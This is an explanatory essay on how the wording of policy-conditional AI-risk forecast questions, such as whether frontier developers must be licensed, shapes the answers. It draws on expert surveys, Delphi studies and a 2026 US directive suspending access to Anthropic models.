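# Defining "with" and "without" a policy in forecasts of AI risk

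## What a policy-conditional risk question asks

A policy-conditional risk question asks for the probability of a harm given that a stated policy is, or is not, in place. Researchers ask experts and experienced forecasters such questions to learn how much a law, treaty or safety measure would change the danger from artificial intelligence (AI). One example is "What is the probability that AI kills more than 10% of people by 2050 if frontier AI developers must be licensed?" Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable AI models. A licensing law would forbid them to train, or perhaps only to release, such a model without government permission.

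The words after "if" are the condition. Respondents assume it is true when answering, even if they think no legislature will ever pass such a law. The deaths are the outcome, and 2050 is the horizon, the date by which they must occur to count.

### Conditional probability and the effect of a policy

The probability of a harm given a policy has a standard definition:

P(harm | policy) = P(harm and policy) / P(policy)

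In words: keep only the futures in which the policy exists, and find the share of them in which the harm occurs. Suppose a forecaster pictures 100 equally likely futures. Governments license frontier developers in 20 of them, and AI kills more than 10% of people in 1 of those 20. In the 80 futures without licensing, it does so in 8. The forecaster's answer to the licensing question is 1/20, or 5%, and the matching answer without licensing is 8/80, or 10%. The effect of the policy is the difference between the two:

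effect = P(harm | policy) − P(harm | no policy) = 5% − 10% = −5 percentage points

An answer of 5% on its own therefore doesn't show whether licensing helps. The forecaster must also give the probability of harm without licensing, and the overall probability of harm can't replace it. The overall probability is 9 futures in 100, or 9%. Subtracting that from 5% gives −4 points, which understates the effect of licensing because the 9% already includes the futures with licensing. The more likely the forecaster thinks the policy is, the larger the understatement. Even the correct subtraction measures the effect of licensing only if the 20 futures with it resemble the 80 without it in everything else that matters. They may not, since legislators usually have a reason for passing such a law.

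The baseline is the world without the policy, against which one measures the policy's effect, and it is easy to pick the wrong one. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) studied whether large language models, the systems behind chatbots, could help people cause epidemics. They asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters, people with a record of high accuracy in past forecasting tournaments, about the risk of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 with more than 100,000 deaths. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the risk at 0.3% without any conditions, and at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza virus. The estimate fell to 0.4% if, in that same world, AI companies also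 guarded their models against jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safety training) and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders.

The baseline for the safeguards is 1.25%, not the 0.3% that the institute calls the baseline. The safeguards lower the risk by 0.85 percentage points, or about two thirds, to 0.4%. Anyone who subtracted 0.3% from that 0.4% would conclude that the safeguards made an epidemic slightly more likely. The condition combines a company practice with a legal duty, so the 0.85 points cannot be divided between them.

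### What the licensing question leaves open

The biorisk condition at least says which measures are in force. The licensing question leaves four things to the respondent's imagination.

The baseline, "without licensing", could mean that governments adopt no new AI rules, or that they adopt whatever they would have chosen instead, such as compulsory testing. Enforcement could be strict, with inspectors shutting down unlicensed training runs, or weak, with an understaffed office approving every application. The requirement could apply to developers in the United States alone or in every country with enough computing power to train a frontier model. Licences could become compulsory in 2028, or in 2045, when only five years of the forecast period remain.

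Each combination of such details is a version of the policy, one concrete way in which the condition could come true. If each of four details has two possible readings, there are sixteen versions. A condition is underspecified when several materially different versions would satisfy it, as is clearly the case with "frontier AI developers must be licensed". One forecaster might expect a licensing office in Washington that approves everything from 2045 onwards, while another expects a worldwide inspectorate from 2028, so their forecasts would be about different worlds.

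### Who asks, and for what decisions

Vagueness of this kind would matter little if nobody acted on the answers. But the people who collect them mostly want to influence policy.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which an anonymous panel answers a survey in several rounds and sees the other members' answers and reasons between rounds. The 272 experts rated 24 risks over five years under two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments keep existing practices and add no further measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to address risks from AI". On average, the experts put the probability of catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities at 21.5% under business as usual and about 12% with mitigations. Saeri and colleagues want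 such figures to help decision-makers divide limited resources among the risks. Co-author Peter Slattery told MIT Sloan that a key aim was to work out who needs to do what differently.

Forecasting platforms have the same aim. In 2023 Metaculus, which collects and combines forecasts online, held a workshop with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that had just called for a six-month pause in leading AI development. Most of the questions concerned either the odds of a policy given an earlier event, such as restrictions on computing power after a frightening incident, or the odds of a grave development, such as AI that improves itself, with or without a policy. The licensing question is of the second kind. The organisers meant the project to support US policymakers, though Metaculus warned against treating the forecasts as authoritative because only five or six people, on average, answered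 each question.

In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argued that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to producing forecasts people can act on. Later that year, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts forecast existential and catastrophic risks, according to Hadshar and the institute. A minister can use a bare probability of catastrophe to judge how worried to be, but not to decide which bill to support. The institute now lists "conditional policy forecasts" among its main kinds of work in *About FRI*, as a way to find the most promising policies.

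In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, the economist Jason Abaluck (2026) proposes a law under which AI forecasting systems with access to developers' code and research notes would estimate the probability of disaster if current work continues, and a high enough estimate would trigger a pause. Abaluck concedes that a regulator would learn more from forecasts of how each possible regulation changes the risk, but leaves them out because they would depend heavily on the regulation's details. The forecasts most useful for choosing a policy are therefore also the ones that vague wording would affect most.

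### Ambiguity and disagreement

Suppose experts' answers to the licensing question range from 1% to 20%. They may disagree about licensing, they may have interpreted the question differently, or both.

Invented numbers show how. Imagine two people, one who trusts regulation and one who doubts it, and two versions of the law.

| | Probability of harm under a weak law | Probability of harm under a strict law |
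|---|---|---|
| Trusts regulation | 4% | 1% |
| Doubts regulation | 9% | 4% |

An ambiguous policy condition can create apparent disagreement, and it can just as easily hide real disagreement. Two people who both trust regulation and agree about everything will answer 4% and 1% if one pictures the weak law and the other the strict one. The reverse case is harder to notice. If the person who trusts regulation pictures the weak law and the doubter pictures the strict one, both answer 4%. A survey would record perfect agreement, although their estimates differ by a factor of two or more on every version of the policy.

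A question can also be ambiguous about the outcome. In the licensing question, "AI kills" might or might not include a war in which armies relied on AI to pick targets. Researchers have often defined the outcome more carefully than the policy. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) defines extinction by AI as the human population falling below 5,000 at any time before 2100, with AI as a proximate cause. But thresholds differ enormously between studies. For Saeri and colleagues, a catastrophe could mean more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to institutions and rights. They contrast this with earlier tournament work that used a threshold of 800 million deaths, roughly the 10% in the licensing question. Forecasts for 2030 in that work ran from 0.01% to 0.35%. Because the thresholds differ, the gap between those figures and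 21.5% does not measure how far the two groups differ in outlook.

When forecasters interpret the outcome loosely, their answers with and without the policy tend to shift in the same direction. Misreading the condition shifts only one of the answers, so the whole error ends up in the estimated effect of the policy.

Even when people agree on what a question means, they still disagree widely about what AI or a policy will do. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics spent eight weeks considering each other's arguments. The worried group's median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding cannot explain much of the gap. One of the main sources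 of the dispute was how adequately society would respond to dangerous AI. In the licensing question, that dispute would affect the baseline, because someone who expects governments to respond well without a licensing law will expect the law to add less.

Economists show a similar pattern. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, found that most of the variation in experts' economic forecasts came from different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less from different beliefs about how fast AI would progress.

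The remedies differ too. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, sorts the premises behind disputes over AI risk into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. Better wording can resolve only definitional disputes. Evidence can help with factual and causal ones. The Forecasting Research Institute reports in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* that biorisk forecasts converged after respondents saw the results of a laboratory trial along with one another's forecasts. Saeri and colleagues expect the rounds of a Delphi study to remove what they call artificial disagreement, which includes disputes that rest on misunderstood definitions. That works when a term has been defined, but their panel had no definition of "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" beyond the phrase itself.

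### The clairvoyance test

Decision analysts check for ambiguity with a simple test from Ronald Howard, a founder of the field. He imagined a clairvoyant who knows the whole future, including every newspaper and instrument reading, but has no judgement. An event is well defined if the clairvoyant could say whether it happened without asking what you meant. Howard wrote in *Decision Analysis* (1988) that the test is meant to ensure "we know what we are talking about" before we argue over what to say about it.

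The clairvoyant could not answer the licensing question as worded. The question does not specify the country or year in which frontier developers must be licensed, whether a statute would count if a court had suspended it, or whether computing power or model capabilities make a developer "frontier". The outcome also needs a clearer definition, because the clairvoyant can count deaths but needs a rule for deciding which ones to attribute to AI. Words such as "adequate", "meaningful" or "pragmatic" seem informative to a human expert but are useless to the clairvoyant, who can look up facts but has no judgement.

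The condition could instead read: "On 1 January 2030 a US federal statute is in force that forbids training any AI model with more than 10^27 arithmetic operations without a federal licence." The clairvoyant can answer yes or no, but the answer would be yes whether every developer obeys the statute or every developer ignores it. A condition can therefore pass the test and still be underspecified. The test establishes whether one can tell that the policy happened, but a forecaster also needs to know which version of the policy to picture.

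If Congress never passes the statute, even full knowledge of the actual future would not reveal how many people would have died under it. However the question is worded, events can resolve at most one of the two probabilities in the effect.

### Three views on wording

Saeri and colleagues responded to these difficulties by deliberately keeping their scenarios brief. They feared that a more specific description, such as spending a stated percentage of GDP, would anchor respondents on a number whose practical meaning even experts could not judge. With a brief description, respondents can average over the versions of the policy that seem likely. They accept that their experts may therefore have imagined different sets of policies.

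Abaluck wants forecasts to be as specific as the contracts on Polymarket or Kalshi, exchanges where people bet on events and the written rules must determine who gets paid. Each forecast has to specify the conditioning event, the outcome and its severity, the time horizon, the population covered and the causal role of the AI model. A forecast about licensing would therefore have to answer most of the clairvoyant's questions in writing.

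The remaining view concerns where the policy comes from. If respondents treat licensing as something the world produced, they can also infer something from its adoption, perhaps that an AI accident has frightened legislators. If they are told that someone imposes the policy from outside, only the policy's own effects should change their forecast. The survey by Karger and colleagues came close to this. As the Forecasting Research Institute describes it, respondents forecast the impact of six economic policies, each "implemented in isolation". Economists gave one of them, a job retraining programme, a 10% chance of adoption, and still estimated that it would raise labour force participation by one percentage point if AI advanced rapidly. Survey designers can both describe a policy in detail, so that respondents picture the same law, and specify that it is imposed from outside, which limits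 what respondents infer from its existence.

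## The case for describing the policy briefly

A legislator who votes for a licensing law has limited influence over what happens to it afterward. A later government may underfund the licensing office, a court may narrow the law, and China may or may not pass a similar one. Before voting, the legislator needs to know how much the law would reduce the risk, given how likely each of these outcomes is. A brief condition such as "if frontier AI developers must be licensed" lets respondents take those likelihoods into account. If the question instead stipulates strict worldwide enforcement, the answer applies to a law that may never exist, and supporters of a weak bill could still quote it.

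Detail can also distort the answers. Anchoring is the tendency of people's estimates to drift towards a number they have just seen, even an uninformative one. Saeri and colleagues avoided defining mitigations as a share of GDP for this reason. A spending figure also leaves respondents to guess what the money would buy. According to their supplementary material, a detailed scenario would have built in assumptions about future policy that experts might reasonably reject. But with no description at all, some experts would have assumed the best possible mitigations and others the worst, and nobody could have interpreted the results.

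Fatigue is another reason to describe the policy briefly. The experts in that study rated only the risks they knew about, on average about eight of the 24. For each risk, they spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, once per scenario. They also rated the vulnerability and responsibility of seven kinds of actor, and the vulnerability of 14 economic sectors. Each risk therefore required 38 numbers, or roughly 300 for an expert with eight risks. Describing three versions of the mitigations instead of one would have added ten numbers per risk. Saeri and colleagues said they didn't divide the risks more finely because of the burden on experts, and the same reasoning applies to policies.

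The worry about anchoring is a reason to leave out figures that respondents cannot interpret, but not to leave out whether inspectors can shut down an unlicensed training run, which anyone can picture. Every extra detail adds to fatigue, but a sentence about enforcement takes only seconds to read, and most of the extra work comes from asking about several versions of the policy separately. The best argument for brevity is therefore that the legislator needs a realistic forecast, and that argument depends on respondents actually considering the different ways the policy might turn out.

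### The Delphi study

Saeri and colleagues used brief wording in a large study. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and ran three rounds between September and November 2025. All three rounds were completed by 214 experts, and between 34 and 163 rated each risk. The forecasts ran to late 2030.

The table gives the panel's average probability of catastrophe for five of the risks, first under "Business as Usual", which is only one kind of baseline, and then under the scenario with "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts".

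| Risk | Business as Usual | Pragmatic Mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

Misalignment here means AI acting against human goals or values. Competitive dynamics means companies or states racing each other and releasing unsafe systems. Under Business as Usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. With mitigations, five stayed above 10%, and none fell below 5%.

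The risk from competitive dynamics falls by more than half, a larger proportional drop than for dangerous capabilities. Saeri and colleagues suggest that the risks that fell furthest may be easier to reduce, that mitigations for them may already be under way, or that they may have started higher and had further to fall. The larger drop therefore may not show that pragmatic efforts work especially well against races. Different groups of experts also rated the two risks, 68 for competitive dynamics and 120 for dangerous capabilities. Because the policy was described briefly, the smaller group may have pictured stronger measures. Saeri and colleagues concede in a footnote that experts may have imagined "different policy packages", and they call the result noise in the comparison between the two scenarios.

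### What a brief question measures

Suppose the versions of a policy do not overlap and together cover every way the condition could come true. Then

P(harm | policy) = sum over versions of P(version | policy) × P(harm | version)

P(version | policy) is the chance that the policy, if it exists, takes that form. These chances add up to 1, so the answer to a question that describes the policy briefly is the average of the risk under each version, weighted by the chance of that version.

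An invented example shows how much a forecast can depend on the probabilities given to different versions of a law. The risk is 5% without the law. The law could turn out in three ways, and two respondents agree on the risk under each but disagree on how likely each version is.

| Version of the law | Risk | Reduction from 5% | First respondent's weight | Second respondent's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
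| On paper only | 4.9% | 0.1 points | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Enforced in the US | 4% | 1 point | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Enforced in the US and China | 2% | 3 points | 0.1 | 0.6 |

Their answers to the brief question are:

First respondent: 0.7 × 4.9% + 0.2 × 4% + 0.1 × 2% = 4.43%

Second respondent: 0.1 × 4.9% + 0.3 × 4% + 0.6 × 2% = 2.89%

The first respondent therefore reports a reduction of 0.57 points and the second a reduction of 2.11 points, nearly four times as much. Neither has made a mistake. They disagree about whether the US government would enforce the law and whether China would join in, but a reader of the survey would probably conclude that they disagree about whether licensing makes AI safer.

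The reported reduction also depends heavily on an unlikely version of the policy. The first respondent gives a joint US-China law only a 10% chance, but that version accounts for 0.3 of the 0.57-point reduction. If the respondent moved another 10 percentage points of probability from the paper law to the joint law, the reported reduction would rise by half, to 0.86 points.

A defender of brief wording can accept all of this. Nobody knows how a licensing law would turn out, so a good forecast should reflect that uncertainty. The two reductions average 1.34 points, the same result as averaging the two respondents' weights and applying them to the effects they agree on. That is a reasonable estimate for a legislator with no better view of the politics. In a large panel, some experts will expect too much enforcement and others too little, and these errors will partly cancel out.

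Errors that the experts share will not cancel out, however many of them answer. To answer a brief question, they must combine forecasts about AI and politics in a single number, and people who are good at the first may be poor at the second. The Delphi panel was better qualified than most, since 155 of its members claimed expertise in failures of AI governance, although only 12 said they worked in government.

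The average is also less useful to anyone who can choose the version of the policy. An official drafting the law might be able to secure money for inspectors, and so needs to know that enforcing the law in the US is worth 0.9 points more than leaving it unenforced. Neither 0.57 nor 2.11 shows this. The brief question suits people who can't change the policy, such as a voter or a legislator facing a finished bill.

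### Do respondents average?

The formula describes what careful respondents would do. Less careful ones might consider only the version of the policy they think most likely. In the example, the first respondent would then report a reduction of 0.1 points, based on the paper law alone, and the second would report 3 points, based on the joint US-China law alone. Their answers would differ by a factor of thirty instead of four, and neither would be the realistic forecast that the legislator wanted.

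The comments that Saeri and colleagues published alongside their results suggest that some experts did average over how well the mitigations might be carried out. One, writing about discrimination by AI systems, still gave a 20% chance of severe harm with mitigations in place because the measures might be "unevenly applied, insufficiently enforced, or circumvented by competitive pressures". The case for a brief description relies on experts reasoning this way.

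Other experts listed a set of measures and said much less about whether anyone would carry them out. For dangerous capabilities, one imagined controls on computing power, compulsory testing before release and incident reporting. For the loss of human agency, another thought that practical mitigations would depend on users' understanding of AI. Some of this variety is harmless, because different risks call for different remedies, but the experts also had very different policies in mind for the same risk. On misalignment, one attributed much of the reduction to slower AI progress and to rules forcing AI companies to adopt basic security, while others proposed research on aligning AI with human values, or keeping humans in command.

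The wording excluded some policies, but experts differed on which ones. One objected to the term "cost-effective", arguing that nobody economises on safety in nuclear power. Another, considering the concentration of power in a few companies, took "pragmatic mitigations" to mean safety measures and not action against monopolies, and so saw little reason for the risk to fall. An expert who counted competition law as a pragmatic mitigation might have expected a larger drop.

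Before the main study, Saeri and colleagues had six people complete the survey while thinking aloud. These testers understood "pragmatic mitigations" as the researchers had intended, to mean realistic near-term interventions and not an ideal or a worst case. This is evidence that the phrase ruled out the extremes. The phrase still covers a wide range of cases, since a law can be realistic whether the authorities enforce it or neglect it.

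Some respondents may not have pictured a particular policy, and may simply have taken a few points off their first answer because they were told somebody was making an effort. One expert noticed that the scenarios differed by about five points on overreliance on AI and wondered how much of this came from a bias towards round numbers. On a severity scale from 1 to 5, the average fell by between 0.36 and 0.53 points for each of the 24 risks, which range from toxic content to weapons, although real policies would probably work much better against some of these than others. The similar drops could mean that respondents lowered every answer without considering specific policies, but they could also mean that respondents expected governments and companies to make some effort on everything.

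Further rounds of a Delphi study only partly protect against experts picturing different policies. An expert who sees that most of the panel chose a lower number can move towards it while still picturing the same policy as before. Reading other experts' reasons helps more, if those experts say which measures they have in mind.

Brief conditions also change easily when summarised. The experts had to assume that organisations and governments "make" efforts, and efforts can fail. In their abstract, Saeri and colleagues describe a scenario in which "pragmatic mitigations are implemented", and MIT Sloan wrote of "the application of cost-effective, reasonable interventions". Both phrases suggest that the measures are in place. If an expert's 12% partly reflects the chance that efforts fail, a reader of either summary would overestimate the danger that remains once mitigations are working.

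### A treaty and 53 goals

In 2026 the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a US think tank, used an equally brief condition for an international agreement. The questionnaire for its *AI and the Next Global Order* listed the event "A binding international AI treaty or governance framework is adopted". Respondents rated how far this event, if it happened within three years, would shift their expectations for 2035. They separately rated the shift in how many actors would be able to build frontier AI and in how coherent international AI governance would be. CFR did not ask how the treaty would change the probability of a catastrophe, so the ratings concern possible steps towards safety and cannot be converted into a reduction in risk.

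*How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power by 2035*, by Brandt and Segal, reports a survey that drew 362 responses between April and June 2026, about a third of them incomplete. More than 70% of respondents thought that a binding treaty would make governance more coherent, which is unsurprising because a binding treaty is itself a form of coherent governance. Less predictably, 43% thought a treaty would concentrate AI capabilities in fewer hands. Brandt and Segal suggest that these respondents may have had Cold War arms control in mind and imagined a treaty that limits the number of frontier developers.

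They had to guess because the word "binding" leaves open what the parties must do. A treaty that obliged rich countries to share computing power could spread capabilities instead. Every version in the licensing example reduced the risk, though by different amounts, but some versions of the treaty may raise the risk while others lower it. An average close to zero could therefore mean that the treaty does nothing or that it has a large effect whose direction nobody can predict. A government deciding whether to open negotiations would want to know which of these is true.

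CFR described a treaty vaguely when asking about its effects, but much more precisely when asking about its likelihood elsewhere in the questionnaire. There, it asked how likely it was that a multilateral treaty with legally binding obligations on the development or deployment of frontier AI would be in force by 2035. The treaty also had to include verification or enforcement "beyond voluntary reporting", comparable to the safeguards system of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons.

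A survey can keep the condition brief and still learn something about the versions respondents had in mind by asking a separate question. In one multiple-choice question, CFR asked who would most likely have driven a binding framework if one emerged by 2035, and offered six options, including the European Union, a UN-led process and a bilateral agreement between the US and China. Brandt and Segal report that the US-China agreement was the most common choice. However, they present these answers separately from the ratings of the treaty's effects, so it is unclear whether the people who expected a US-China deal were the ones who expected capabilities to become more concentrated.

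An earlier survey, Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, used broad wording to help funders. In late 2022, the think tank approached 229 people it considered knowledgeable about AI governance from a longtermist perspective, which gives great weight to the distant future, and received 107 responses. Respondents said how they would feel about funding going to each of 53 "intermediate goals", which the survey defined as more specific than "reduce existential AI accident risk" but less specific than a particular intervention. It illustrated the term with examples from global health and development, such as better or cheaper malaria vaccines.

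The public announcement includes this definition but not the wording of the 53 goals. The wording is in a fuller report, which Rethink Priorities makes available by link on condition that readers follow its policy on sharing the contents. The public record therefore doesn't show how much each goal left unspecified, but by definition the goals were more general than concrete policies.

For a funder, that level of generality makes sense. A grant pays for a chance of reaching a goal in some form, and the funder rarely controls which form. But Rethink Priorities asked about existential risk in a separate question and did not ask how achieving each goal would change it. A respondent might have been lukewarm about a goal because it would do little good, because nobody was likely to achieve it, or because it already had enough money. The answers can help a funder decide where to look next, but they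 do not give a probability of catastrophe with or without any of the 53 goals.

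## The case for specifying the policy like a contract

The forecasts in Abaluck's proposed law need to be worded as precisely as contracts on a betting exchange, because a lot of money would depend on them. A company facing an order to pause its work would look for any reading of the question under which the forecast did not apply to it.

Abaluck illustrates the five components of such a forecast with a hypothetical OpenAI model called GPT-7.

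| Component | Example |
|---|---|
| Conditioning event | OpenAI opens GPT-7 to outside developers before 1 June 2028 without enhanced biosecurity safeguards |
| Outcome and severity | An AI-assisted biological incident kills at least 1 million people |
| Horizon | By 1 June 2029 |
| Population covered | People anywhere in the world |
| Causal role of the model | The incident would not have happened without access to GPT-7, or that access contributed substantially to it |

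The last component fills a gap in the licensing question, which specifies only that "AI kills" people. Without this component, a forecaster might count an attack by someone who used GPT-7 only to translate an email.

The example is still looser than a real contract. Abaluck gives three examples of what "enhanced" means: training the model to refuse dangerous biology requests, checking the identity of customers who make high-risk queries, and giving different users different levels of access. It is unclear whether the condition holds if OpenAI adopts only one of them. The causal component is even harder to settle, because Howard's clairvoyant knows everything that will happen, but not what would have happened if GPT-7 had never existed. Somebody would have to judge that, and an exchange would name the judge in the contract.

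The condition also describes a world without the safeguards. To estimate how much they would help, a regulator would need a second, equally careful forecast for a world with them. Abaluck omits such forecasts because they would depend so heavily on a regulation's details, and relies instead on the risk under a company's current plans. That risk can show that some action is needed, but not which action. Current plans are also easier to specify, because the AI forecasting systems could read them in the company's code and research notes, which they could not do for a regulation that nobody has drafted.

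### Six policies with rates and thresholds

Abaluck also co-authored an economic study with Karger and colleagues that gave respondents detailed descriptions of six US policies. The Forecasting Research Institute helped to run the survey between October 2025 and February 2026, and the final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. They forecast economic growth and labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, so the results don't directly measure the risk of catastrophe. But the policy descriptions are far fuller than "pragmatic mitigations" or "a binding treaty".

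The table gives the main terms of each policy and the economists' median answers. Effects on annual growth over the five years to 2030 and on participation at the start of 2030 are in percentage points. VAT is value-added tax, here charged on all goods and services.

| Policy | Main terms | Effect on growth | Effect on participation | Chance of implementation by end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
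| Retraining support | Up to $25,000 a year for two years of courses; 0.5% payroll tax | +0.1 | +0.5 | 10% |
| Unemployment insurance | 75% of previous salary for up to 18 months; employers' payroll tax rises from 6% to 15% on the first $7,000 of pay | 0 | 0 | 10% |
| Universal basic income | $1,000 a month for every adult citizen; 15% VAT | 0 | −2 | 0.4% |
| Manhattan Project for AI | 0.4% of GDP a year to improve AI; 0.7% VAT | +0.3 | 0 | 15% |
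| Compute tax | $50 per megawatt-hour (MWh) on AI electricity use above 100,000 MWh a year; consumers receive the revenue | 0 | 0 | 6.6% |
| Job guarantee | A job at $15 an hour or more for any adult who wants one; 0.5% VAT | 0 | +1 | 0.8% |

The full descriptions give more detail. Under the compute tax, an organisation that used 1 million MWh for AI in a year would pay $50 on each of the 900,000 MWh above the threshold, or $45 million. The tax covers electricity a company generates on site but exempts electricity used for models with fewer than a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Data centres above one megawatt must install certified meters and report their consumption every month.

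Respondents first forecast growth and participation if the United States implemented none of the six policies by the end of 2026. They then repeated the forecasts for each policy, assuming that the country implemented exactly one. These questions cover seven of the 64 possible combinations. A Congress willing to pay everyone a basic income might well guarantee jobs too, so without the word "exactly" some respondents would have included both in their estimate for the basic income. However, adding the estimates together would not reliably give the effect of a package, because one policy may weaken or strengthen another.

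The written explanations suggest that many respondents paid attention to the policies' terms. Karger and colleagues report that the small payroll tax for retraining drew little concern, while the 15% VAT was one of the economists' main objections to the basic income. A few economists thought $1,000 a month was too little to make many people stop working. If the question had said only "a universal basic income", one economist could have pictured $500 a month and another $3,000, and their disagreement would have looked like a dispute about how readily people stop working when they are given money.

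The Manhattan Project policy uses a share of GDP, the kind of figure that Saeri and colleagues avoided, but the amount is also stated in the question as about $120 billion a year, which is easier to picture. Economists also have evidence on what some of these policies do. Karger and colleagues cite research finding that a US programme for workers who lose their jobs to foreign trade shortened unemployment by 1.26 quarters on average. Nobody has comparable data on how licensing affects the risk of catastrophe. A forecaster told that licences are compulsory above 10^27 operations knows which models the law covers, but may have little idea how much the threshold changes the risk.

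### What the detailed text leaves open

The compute tax requires meters and monthly reports, but its description mentions no audits or penalties for false reports. Some respondents suspected that companies would find cheap ways to avoid the tax, and others worried that data centres would move abroad. Their forecasts therefore depend partly on how much compliance they expected, which they had to guess because the question didn't specify it.

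The question also leaves open whether the policy is later repealed. The country has to implement it by the end of 2026, but doesn't have to keep it until 2030 or 2050, the years being forecast. For 2050, the median economist expected a basic income to lower participation by two or three points, depending on how fast AI advances. That makes sense if the payments continue for more than two decades. An economist who expected the next Congress to abolish them should have forecast an effect close to zero, and that answer would also have fit the question as written.

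The Manhattan Project for AI has the largest expected effect on growth of the policies in the survey, but some of the vaguest terms. A government board would choose what to fund, and the faster permits for private builders "could include" energy infrastructure. One economist expected most of the benefit to come from looser restrictions on energy, and dismissed the subsidies as likely to be politicised. Someone who read "could include" as "might not include" would have had much less reason for optimism. The median superforecaster expected the project to add 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points to growth, depending on the AI scenario, and the median AI expert expected 0.4 or 0.5. Different views of government research probably explain much of that gap, but different readings of the permit clause may explain some of it.

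The last column of the table also covers more policies than the columns on effects. Karger and colleagues counted "a similar policy, as judged by an economist panel" when they asked how likely each policy was, but their questions about effects refer only to the policies as described. A law offering $20,000 a year for retraining might therefore count towards the 10% chance, although nobody estimated its effects. Multiplying 10% by half a percentage point does not give the expected gain from retraining laws in general.

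The panel is there to catch such near cases, but Gil (2021), in *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, points out that when an arbiter's decision is hard to predict, forecasters have to predict that decision as well as the event. A superforecaster who gives retraining support a low chance might doubt that Congress will act, or might expect the economists to be strict about what counts as similar.

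### The price of each clause

A survey designer could close these gaps by adding clauses on audits, penalties, permits and repeal, but each clause takes time to read and think about. The policies were only one part of the questionnaire by Karger and colleagues, which took eight hours on average. They paid experts $100 an hour, and 147 of the 4,866 they contacted completed it.

Extra clauses also make the condition less likely, because a law has to satisfy all of them. A forecaster who gives a 20% chance that the United States will have some licensing law for frontier AI by 2030 should give a lower chance that it will have one that satisfies every extra clause.

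| Condition | Share of the laws in the row above that qualify | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Some licensing law | | 20% |
| It covers training as well as release | 1/2 | 10% |
| Inspectors can also shut down unlicensed training runs | 2/5 | 4% |
| The threshold is also exactly 10^27 operations | 1/4 | 1% |

If Congress passes a licensing law, the chance that it matches the full description is 5% (1% divided by 20%). If it doesn't match, the survey will have measured the effect of a different law, and legislators would have to guess whether the difference matters.

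Precision matters more for some clauses than for others. A law that lets inspectors shut down a training run could be much more effective than one that only lets them write letters, so the clause on inspectors may be worth including even though it makes a law that meets the definition less likely. The threshold clause excludes three quarters of the remaining laws, including one with a limit of 1.1 × 10^27 operations, which would probably have almost the same effect as the law specified. Writing "a threshold between 10^26 and 10^28" would keep most of those laws without making the forecast much harder.

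A policy can get a low probability for reasons other than how detailed its description is. The economists gave the basic income a 0.4% chance, mostly because of the politics and a deadline about a year away, even though a similar policy would have counted. A law with no chance of passing can also be worth studying if its effects are large enough. But a survey meant to guide a vote on a bill should describe a policy that could plausibly be that bill.

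### The directive of 12 June 2026

An event in 2026 showed how a tightly worded question can exclude a case that many readers would expect it to include. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) when the US, the UK or the EU would first restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert gave a 50% chance that this would happen by 2030. The survey closed on 10 June.

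Two days later, the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to suspend access to two of its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order covered foreign nationals inside the United States and those employed by Anthropic. To make sure it complied, the company disabled both models for every customer.

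The institute decided that the order did not count because it came after the models' release. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 to the public only three days before the order, according to Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order* (2026). If the same order had come a week earlier, it would have restricted an initial release.

Even then, it might not have met the requirement of "safety grounds". The Commerce Department had used its national security powers over exports, Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic believed the government was worried about a jailbreak of Fable 5, but said the letter gave no details. The government had not published the order either, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) noted, so outsiders could not check its wording against any criteria. The restriction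 was also short, and the Commerce Department ended it on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026).

Small changes in wording would have produced different verdicts on this one order.

| Possible wording | Does the June order satisfy it? |
|---|---|
| A government restricts the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds | No, since Anthropic had already released the models |
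| The US government restricts access to an AI model | Yes |
| The US government orders a company to withdraw an AI model from all users | Arguably not, since the order named only foreign nationals |
| A US restriction on an AI model stays in force for at least 30 days | No, since it lasted 18 days |

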